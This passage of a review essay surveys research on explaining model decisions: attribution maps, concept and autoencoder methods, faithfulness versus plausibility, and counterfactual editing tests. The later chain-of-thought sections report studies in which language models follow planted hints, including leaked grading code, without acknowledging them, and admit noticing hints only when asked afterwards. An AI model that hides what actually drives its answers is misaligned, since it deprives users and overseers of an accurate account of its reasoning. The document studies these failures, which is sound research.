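Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the model that relied on a cue. Even with a warning, only concept activation brought the median below the midpoint. The study presents this as evidence that the tools are ineffective when people use them.

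The explanations did help a little, however. People who saw SmoothGrad or concept activation without a warning gave the model with the cue a median rating of 3 and the clean one a 4, whereas people without explanations rated both the same. Influence functions seem to have made people more doubtful of every model. A one-point drop is a weak signal, and medians on a five-point scale are coarse, but it suggests that some participants noticed something wrong, though not enough to stop a hospital from using a faulty classifier.

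### Can a classifier read the maps better than people?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than people can see. They replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each cue (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier to tell the two groups apart from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, then tested it on the other 30 of each. Its accuracy on this test is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing gives 50%.

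Unlike the measures in Adebayo and colleagues' approach, accuracy has the same meaning for every kind of explanation and has an obvious floor. Cardozo and colleagues showed why a floor matters by scoring maps of pure noise. The noise maps scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on all three earlier measures, almost the same as perfect maps, while the classifier's accuracy on them was 51%. Adebayo and colleagues had found that random images score close to zero on structural similarity, so the two teams probably calculated it differently. That difference also makes the raw values hard to interpret.

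On dSprites, a collection of simple flat shapes, the classifier was 72% to 83% accurate with integrated gradients, depending on the cue, 80% to 89% accurate with influential training examples, and 71% to 74% accurate with extracted concepts. On 3dshapes, which shows simple objects in a room, the classifier identified the models almost perfectly with integrated gradients. It was at least 98% accurate even on images that had no cue and belonged to a class the cue had never accompanied. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those integrated gradients maps that would help a person.

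The subtitle says that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown cues, but the classifier was trained on the explanations of 140 models to detect reliance on this particular cue. A developer with one model and no suspected cue couldn't train such a classifier. The classifier may also have used a consistent difference between the two groups of models that had little to do with the cue. Training it on models that rely on a stripe and testing it on models that rely on a square would be more informative. The study does show that reliance on a cue can leave traces in explanations that people overlook, which is a reason to look for better ways of reading explanations.

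### Attributions that follow bright spots

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, February 2026) reported that image attributions depend mostly on how much a part of the picture stands out, and very little on what the model has learned about it. This may explain the false alarms.

Researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photos. In one version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the label. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it was no help. The third version had no watermarks. When the watermark no longer matched the label, the AUC of networks trained on the first version fell from 0.92 to 0.79, which shows that they had used it.

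The researchers then applied five attribution methods to test photos with and without the watermark. In all three groups of networks, the watermark's area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. Whether the photo had a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method. Whether the network had learned that the watermark predicted the label or that it predicted nothing explained only 2% to 3%. A standard edge-detection filter, which uses no information about the network, produced similar maps.

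The maps assigned watermarks the most importance in networks trained without them. This may be partly accurate, because an unfamiliar mark can affect a network, and these networks' AUC did fall slightly when watermarks appeared. The other two groups provide better evidence that the maps can mislead. Watermarks hardly affected the accuracy of networks trained on the balanced version, yet these networks' maps looked nearly the same as those of networks that relied on watermarks. However, the watermark was only a moderately useful cue, and the maps might differ more for a model that relied on nothing else.

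Part of the effect follows from the formulas. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by *x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ. If the baseline is zero and zero stands for black, a black pixel always gets zero importance, however much the network depends on it, while a bright pixel gets a large multiplier. Clark and colleagues reversed the coding so that zero stood for white, without changing the pictures. In networks trained with watermarks, integrated gradients and two of the other methods then gave the watermark less importance than before.

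This casts doubt on another famous success. In 2019, researchers found that an attribution method highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, and the classifier had apparently learned to use it. Clark and colleagues tested the same method with the same settings and found that it highlights watermarks whether or not they predict anything. The horse classifier may well have relied on the watermark, but the highlight alone wasn't good evidence of it. These findings don't transfer directly to language models, because words don't have brightness and Bastings and colleagues' results on BERT are much better.

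### Using attributions as leads

Researchers can still use a highlight as a lead to test. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) used attribution scores to decide which words to change. A language model rewrote each text by changing its most important words while trying to keep the meaning, for example by replacing "superb" with "good". An automatic check rejected rewrites that changed the meaning or read unnaturally. If the tested model's answer changed after an accepted rewrite, they counted a failure.

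On sentiment, news topics and software issue reports, editing with attributions found 2.30 times as many failures that passed the check as editing without them. It also showed that the models relied heavily on names and formatting. Some of the failures are doubtful. One of the study's sample rewrites changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", which might change a careful reader's answer too.

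Collecting many explanations can reveal a pattern that is hard to see in any one of them. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) tried this with classifiers they had trained on clips where the target sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter. They then kept only the moments that most affected each answer, had six audio models describe them, and used a language model to list the descriptions that recurred for each class.

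Four of the five classifiers had learned the intended shortcut, since they did significantly worse when the accompanying sound was missing. The lists clearly exposed three of these shortcuts: laughter for applause, male speech for cars, and speech for liquids. The fourth, wind for birds, appeared only as "continuous sound". The fifth classifier hadn't learned to use its intended cue, a clock, and no clock appeared on its list. Bolaños and colleagues didn't tell the system which cue to look for, so this test is closer to real discovery than most of the tests on images. The lists also included false descriptions, such as "sneezing" for a small dog's bark, so a person still has to listen to the clips.

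### Proposing cues and testing them

*UNMASK*, from August 2026, starts from the dataset instead of an explanation. It combines an automatic search for cues with its rewriting test, which removes a cue without changing the correct label:

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that is either true or false for any example.
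2. The program runs this code on the whole training set and keeps patterns that are linked to a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. It looks at examples that have the pattern but a different correct label, and checks whether the classifier chooses the associated label unusually often.
4. One language model makes the rewrites and another checks them, and the program measures how the classifier's answer changes.

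The measure in the last step is

Δ*p* = *p*(label | rewritten example) − *p*(label | original example)

The classifier counts as relying on a pattern if its probability for the label falls by more than about three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label.

On MultiNLI, the search produced ten patterns, including three versions of word overlap, negation in the hypothesis, and hypothesis length. BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Three patterns linked to contradiction affected BERT but had almost no effect on RoBERTa, a difference nobody could have found from the dataset alone.

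This is good evidence that the testing works, but weaker evidence that the search can find something new. Researchers had described MultiNLI's artefacts many times since 2018, so the training data of the language model that proposed the patterns probably included those descriptions. The toxic-comment dataset CivilComments is a slightly harder case. The search found patterns covering six of the eight marked identity groups, missing only "male" and "female". A simple ranking of words by their link to the label found none of the groups, because its top ten words were all insults.

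*UNMASK* also searched RewardBench2, a collection of better and worse answers for testing reward models. On safety questions, apologetic refusals were strongly linked to whether an answer was labelled better or worse, as were teacher-like opening phrases on maths questions. The researchers didn't test any reward model on these patterns, so the search doesn't show whether models rely on them.

The method can find only patterns that fit in a line of code, which leaves out most differences of topic or style. Rewriting a sentence also changes more than the target pattern. If an example contains several patterns, the program usually removes them together, so some of the effect attributed to one may come from another.

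### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can look for cues inside a language model with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the model's activations. It turns each list of activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then reconstructs the original from it. For example, it might turn 4,000 activations into 60,000 entries, with only a few dozen active. Researchers hope that each entry, or "feature", stands for one recognisable concept. If so, they could list the features active when an NLI model answers "contradiction", and a feature for negation would appear on the list even if nobody had thought to look for it.

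Results so far are mixed. Lee and colleagues cite one practical success, Sieve, a set of autoencoders for computer code. Adjusting its features for regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, improved a model's results on examples that needed regular expressions. They also describe several failures. The features an autoencoder finds depend on its training text, and a feature for refusing requests found in chat data didn't work on ordinary web text. Changing a feature can also have the intended effect on some inputs and a different effect on others.

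People also have to name the features, usually from the examples that activate them, and a strong correlation in the dataset makes the right name ambiguous. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model and a dataset in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active for all of these people could represent "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model chooses a masculine word because of the person's job, which is a bias, but if it represents "male", the model is only marking gender. Features have the same problem. To tell the two meanings apart, a researcher needs sentences about men who aren't doctors or doctors who aren't men, and has to suspect the correlation to write them.

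## How should an explanation be read when the model may use an unintuitive cue?

People usually judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to them. This works badly for a model that relies on cues no person would use. An accurate account of how such a model reached its answer will sometimes look absurd, so an account that makes sense may be false. Readers therefore need another way to check explanations.

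### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties of explanations that researchers had often mixed up. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the program's real reasoning.

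To see how the two properties combine, take the caption from SNLI's instructions, "Two dogs are running through a field", and the invented hypothesis "The dogs are not moving". The correct label is contradiction. Suppose that a model gives this label, but only because it answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not". Here are four possible explanations of its answer:

| Explanation | Faithful? | Plausible? |
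|---|---|---|
| "Running dogs are moving, so the hypothesis is false." | No | Yes |
| "The hypothesis contains 'not'. The premise made no difference." | Yes | No |
| A highlight on "field" | No | No |
| A highlight on "not" | Yes | Yes |

Someone who chose by common sense would pick the explanation about running dogs, which is false, and reject the only complete and accurate one.

An explanation can be faithful and plausible and still mislead. The highlight on "not" is faithful because the model did use that word, and plausible because the hypothesis would be true without it. But a reader will probably assume that the model compared "not moving" with "running", which it didn't do.

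### Why people can't mark explanations right or wrong

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness shouldn't rely on people's opinions of an explanation. People need the explanation because they don't know how the model works, so they can judge only whether it sounds right.

The same objection applies to "gold" explanations, which are words or image regions that people have marked as the reason for the correct label. Comparing a model's explanation with a gold explanation tests whether the model seems to use what a person would use. In the example above, the false explanation about running dogs would score well.

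Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, show how misleading such a comparison can be. They used a linear classifier of handwritten digits, which can be explained exactly because each pixel contributes its value times its weight. A common test called the Pointing Game checks whether the pixel with the largest contribution lies inside a box around the digit, and it did for every image. Wang and Wang then changed the weights for the top-left corner pixel so that it always had the largest contribution. Because this raised the scores of all the digits equally, the classifier's answers and its accuracy of 79.51% stayed the same. The Pointing Game score fell from 100% to 0%, although the explanations were exact before and after.

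Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against gold explanations needs one qualification. The tokens that Bastings and colleagues planted are also a kind of gold answer, but they mark what the model actually uses rather than what it should use. Finding them is therefore fair evidence that a method is faithful, at least for that kind of cue.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against inferring an explanation's faithfulness from how well people perform with its help. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the rest. If the model answered 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, users who reversed every answer with highlighted punctuation would be right every time, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model had used.

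Tests with users are still worthwhile. Crowd workers in Ribeiro and colleagues' study used LIME's highlights to choose the better newsgroup classifier, which showed that the highlights were useful for that task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats such usefulness, or utility, as a third property to measure alongside faithfulness and plausibility.

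### Degrees of faithfulness

No short explanation can describe everything a large model computes, so there will always be inputs where an explanation method goes wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to keep proving that each method is not perfectly faithful. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a group of similar inputs.

Bastings and colleagues' results support this approach. Ranking words by gradient length worked much better for BERT than for the LSTM, so the method's faithfulness depends on the model. Someone who wants to explain a new model needs to know which of the tested cases it resembles, and may have to plant a cue in the new model to find out.

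### What readers take an explanation to mean

A complete printout of a model's calculations would be perfectly faithful but unusable. People need explanations they can understand, and they interpret those explanations using their experience of other people. Jacovi and Goldberg's later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), examines what happens when that interpretation is wrong.

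The paper studies systems with two parts. A selector chooses some words from a text, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had therefore considered the chosen words a faithful explanation of the classification. A reader naturally assumes that the selector picked out the relevant words and the predictor then used them as evidence.

But the selector may have already determined the answer. For example, it could choose words near the start of a review for "positive" and words near the end for "negative", and the predictor could learn this code without using the words' meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To check whether it was possible, they trained another network to predict a system's answer from only the positions of the chosen words. Its accuracy was 54% to 69% on film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, and 35% to 42% on news articles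 with four topics, where guessing gives 25%. The positions therefore carried some information about the answer, although, as they acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the predictors used it.

They also describe an invented review whose writer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. Suppose the selector has learned to link "Iran" with negative reviews, but has also been trained to choose the words people would choose. It could settle on "negative" because of "Iran" and then pass on only "disappointed". The reader would think the model had made an understandable mistake about one word, when the cause was a prejudice about a country. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reveal this, because the answer would change to "positive".

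For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg object to making plausibility a goal of training. It rewards a system for persuading people, when people who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision. They propose designing the system so that the natural interpretation of its explanation is correct. The model first answers using the whole text, and the selector then looks for words that lead the model to the same answer on their own. The system presents these words only as supporting evidence, and it checks that they do support the answer.

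That claim is more modest, but it can still make a model look better than it is. In the dog example, "not" would pass the check, and so would "dogs are not moving", because it contains "not". The longer highlight wrongly suggests that the model used the verb.

Jacovi and Goldberg add that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. "Because he was thirsty" explains why someone drank water instead of nothing, but not why he chose water over tea. An explanation should therefore compare the model's answer with a specific alternative. For Wang and Wang's digits, this comparison would show that the corner pixel doesn't explain why the classifier chose a 7 instead of a 1, because the pixel adds the same amount to every digit's score.

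### Explanations that models write

Many models now explain their answers in sentences, which seem easier to understand than highlights. But a model can learn to write good explanations without learning to describe its own processing.

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's explanations mention the words that change its answer. They trained T5 models on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations, to give a label and an explanation. They then searched for words that changed the model's label when inserted into a sentence pair. If the new explanation mentioned none of the inserted words, they counted it as unfaithful.

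In one pair, the premise describes a man in a black suit and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", it answered "contradiction", which is correct because the suit is black. But its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which has nothing to do with the colour change that produced the new answer.

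A trained editing program found insertions that changed the label for 50% to 60% of the pairs, depending on the model's design. In 41% to 53% of those cases, the explanation didn't mention the insertion. Atanasova and colleagues note that an inserted word might change the answer indirectly, by making the model rely on a different part of the sentence. Even then, the explanation wouldn't tell a reader that the insertion had changed the answer.

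The researchers also tested explanations by turning them into new sentence pairs. One model's explanation for a "neutral" answer was that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. But given the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat", the same model answered "entailment". In this test, the models' answers contradicted 8% to 10% of all the explanations, although the researchers could build a new pair for fewer than half of them.

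### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Large language models often write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Since the answer comes afterwards, the text might seem more likely to contain the real reason. Researchers test this by planting a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. They look at cases where the hint changes the model's answer to the suggested option and calculate

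acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all changed answers

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that suggested answers, and patterns in the worked examples, changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint in 25% of the relevant cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

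Young repeated the test with 12 open models, including newer ones, on 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They also depended on the hint, and the rate was only 35.5% when the hint was an answer that the model had supposedly given earlier. By a simple keyword count, models mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but only 28.6% of the time in the final answer text. Young thinks this shows that models suppress the information, but the final text may also omit it because it is a short justification of the answer. In either case, someone who reads only that text will usually not learn about the hint.

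*hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, a 2026 replication run by an automated research system from Redwood Research, covers 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. All of them still followed some hints. The GPT-5.6 models were among those most likely to follow wrong hints, and they rarely mentioned doing so.

For many of the strongest models, developers now release only a summary of the reasoning, so a hint missing from the summary may have been in the full text. This probably doesn't fully explain the missing hints for GPT-5.6, because the earlier GPT-5 also came with summaries, and hints appeared in them fairly often.

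The replication also found that all 30 models were more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was wrong than when it was right. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 after the researchers excluded questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint. This may be because a model can usually find a good argument for a correct answer, so it needs the hint less in its reasoning. If so, reliance on a cue is harder to notice when the answer is correct, and people also have less reason to look for it then.

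### How much the rates depend on the test

It is often difficult to judge whether a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint. In one question from the replication, a mentally competent 87-year-old patient refuses insulin, and leaked grading code marks "seek a court order to appoint a legal guardian" as correct. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning refers to the code several times but repeatedly concludes that the patient's refusal should stand. Its final answer is still to seek a guardian, which it justifies by citing her age, her isolation and the hospital's liability. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that this acknowledged the hint, but Claude 3 Opus did not. R1's overall rate of acknowledging hints was close to the 2025 figure when Claude 3 Opus was the judge, and much higher when Claude Opus 4.8 was.

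In a companion paper, Young (2026) applied three automatic judging methods to the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning and got overall faithfulness rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. Comparing two studies that used different judging methods therefore can't show whether newer models are more faithful.

Asking a model directly doesn't solve the problem. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models mentioned the hint in only 20.7% of cases, but this includes many cases where the hint had no effect on the answer, so there was little reason to mention it. When Mehta asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that the models had noticed the hints and chosen not to report them.

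Another of Mehta's results makes such admissions hard to trust. When prompted to look for hints and report them, models always mentioned the planted ones, but also reported hints in 68.2% of questions that contained none. A model's statement that a cue influenced it therefore needs checking as much as an explanation that mentions no cue.

A cue can also come from outside the user's question, such as a retrieved email that reveals the user's political views. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models by giving them the same information about a user's preferences, either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. In all 15, the reasoning less often recorded a decision to adapt the answer to those preferences when the information came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage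 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

The decision was also less likely to appear in the reasoning when the model had to infer the user's preference from raw emails or notes instead of reading a summary. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help. Each question had only two sides, so some answers may have matched the user's preference by coincidence, in which case there was no decision to record.

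### Is an omission a falsehood?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that an explanation that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. They tested three small models whose reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80% of the relevant cases. In many settings, replacing that reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of these cases, and in one setting it did so in 60%. Where the answer changed, the written reasoning had helped to produce the original answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

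They also generated many explanations for each question and calculated the chance that at least one in a group of *k* would mention the hint. With *n* explanations, *c* of which mention it, this is

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For one model and the professor hint, the result was close to 90% with 16 explanations. For hints in the form of hidden data or black squares, generating more explanations made little difference.

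The 90% figure is less reassuring for someone who reads only one explanation. If one explanation in ten mentions the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, but that reader would still miss the hint nine times out of ten. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false, but someone checking for a particular cue needs the explanation to mention it.

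Accounts differ on why a hint goes unmentioned. *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that models write statements that help them reach an answer, and that mentioning the hint may not help. On this account, the hint affects the individual steps, and the model doesn't just make up a justification at the end. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes a case where the answer looks more like it was settled before the reasoning began. The small model Qwen3-1.7B gave the suggested answer 95% of the time with the suggestion present and 37% of the time without it. With the suggestion present, most of the written steps had no appreciable effect on the outcome. Both accounts could be correct for different models and hints.

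Other tests of faithfulness don't resolve this, because they often disagree. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, compared a small Gemma 2 model with its chat-trained version on e-SNLI. The chat-trained version scored higher on an insertion test like that of Atanasova and colleagues (56, up from 25), but about the same on a test based on feature attributions (64, compared with 65). The insertion test counts a model as faithful whenever the inserted word leaves its answer unchanged, so a more stable model gets a higher score even if its explanations are no better.

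Written reasoning can still be useful to someone who doesn't take it at face value. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that its experiments suggest the reasoning might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model, even if it leaves some things out.

### Scoring explanations without reading them

Researchers also use language models to grade explanations, and the grading data can have artefacts too. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined grades for explanations of sparse autoencoder features. In a common test called fuzzing, the grader receives a proposed explanation, such as "words for colours", and short passages with some tokens marked, and must decide whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In positive passages, the marks show where the feature was strongly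 active. In negative passages, the feature was inactive, and a program chooses the marks at random.

In tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for such features, the negative passages had more marks than the positive ones. For GPT-2 features, the averages were 3.6 and 1.9. A rule can therefore sort the passages by counting marks, without using the explanation or the words. Chen measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative passages. The counting rule scored 0.969 when Chen supplied the number of marks in the negative passages, while the language-model graders scored 0.838. A version that inferred this number from the unlabelled passages scored 0.902 on 500 new features, while the graders scored 0.844.

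This resembles the hypothesis-only test, with the explanation left out instead of the premise, and it has the same limitation. The rule's success doesn't show that the graders relied on the marks. Chen found that neither of two graders followed the mark count, and that removing the cues didn't change the score of the grader tested. The results do show that a grade of 0.838 on this data is weak evidence that an explanation is good, but they don't show that published rankings of features were wrong.

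Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about an explanation only if the grader beats every rule that ignores the explanation, and no longer does so when given a different feature's explanation. On passages built without the cues, one grader was clearly using the explanations. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the features' real activity when it had the right explanations, and 0.013 when the explanations were shuffled.

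Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, find a similar weakness in a method that describes a model's activations in English. One network writes the description, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from it. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activations, but not that it is true, just as a library's shelf number identifies a book without describing its contents.

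### Testing an explanation

Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A diagram of the model's internal features suggested that a feature for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". This was only a hypothesis until the researchers replaced that feature with one for California and the model answered "Sacramento".

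Most people can't change a model's internal features, but they can change its input. The method has four steps:

1. State the explanation as a claim about what the model uses.
2. Think of at least one other explanation for the same answer.
3. Find an edit for which the explanations predict different answers, and write down the predictions.
4. Run the edited input and compare the results.

The choice of edit matters, as the example about the dogs shows. The last two columns give the answer that each explanation predicts.

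| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Model relies on "not" | Model compares the actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dogs are running through a field | The dogs are moving | Entailment | No longer "contradiction" | Entailment |
| Two dogs are lying still in a field | The dogs are not moving | Entailment | Contradiction | Entailment |
| Two dogs are running through a field | The dogs are motionless | Contradiction | "Contradiction" less likely | Contradiction |

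Deleting "not" is the obvious edit, but it can't distinguish the two explanations because the answer should change under either one. The other two edits can distinguish them. Srikanth and Rudinger used the first when they rewrote premises to change the correct label while keeping the cue. *UNMASK* uses the second, which removes the cue without changing the label.

One edited pair isn't enough, because models can react to edits unrelated to the suspected cue, as GPT-5.2 did when Clarke and colleagues deleted "hard" from "hard-working". The test therefore needs many pairs and some control edits, such as changing "field" to "meadow". Suppose removing "not" changes the model's answer in 40 of 100 pairs, while control edits of a similar size change it in 15. Only the difference of 25 pairs is evidence that the model relies on "not".

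If the answer stays the same when a cue is removed, the model may still have used that cue. For example, if "not" and another cue both point to contradiction, the model may keep its answer after losing one of them. Where the model's probabilities are available, the cue's effect can still be detected as a drop in the probability of "contradiction".

The same approach works for written reasoning, whether or not it mentions the cue. Someone who suspects that a chatbot is agreeing with their opinion can remove or reverse the opinion in the question and ask again several times in new conversations. If the answer changes with the opinion, the opinion is influencing it, however good the stated reasons are. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) applies this idea to training, with the aim that a reader can use a model's reasoning to predict its answer to an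 altered question.

An explanation that passes these tests still only describes the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a very accurate model doesn't show how the world works. If a medical model relies on a mark in an X-ray, the mark may be an undiscovered sign of disease or a label from one hospital. Editing the image can show that the model uses the mark, but researchers need evidence about patients to find out what the mark means.
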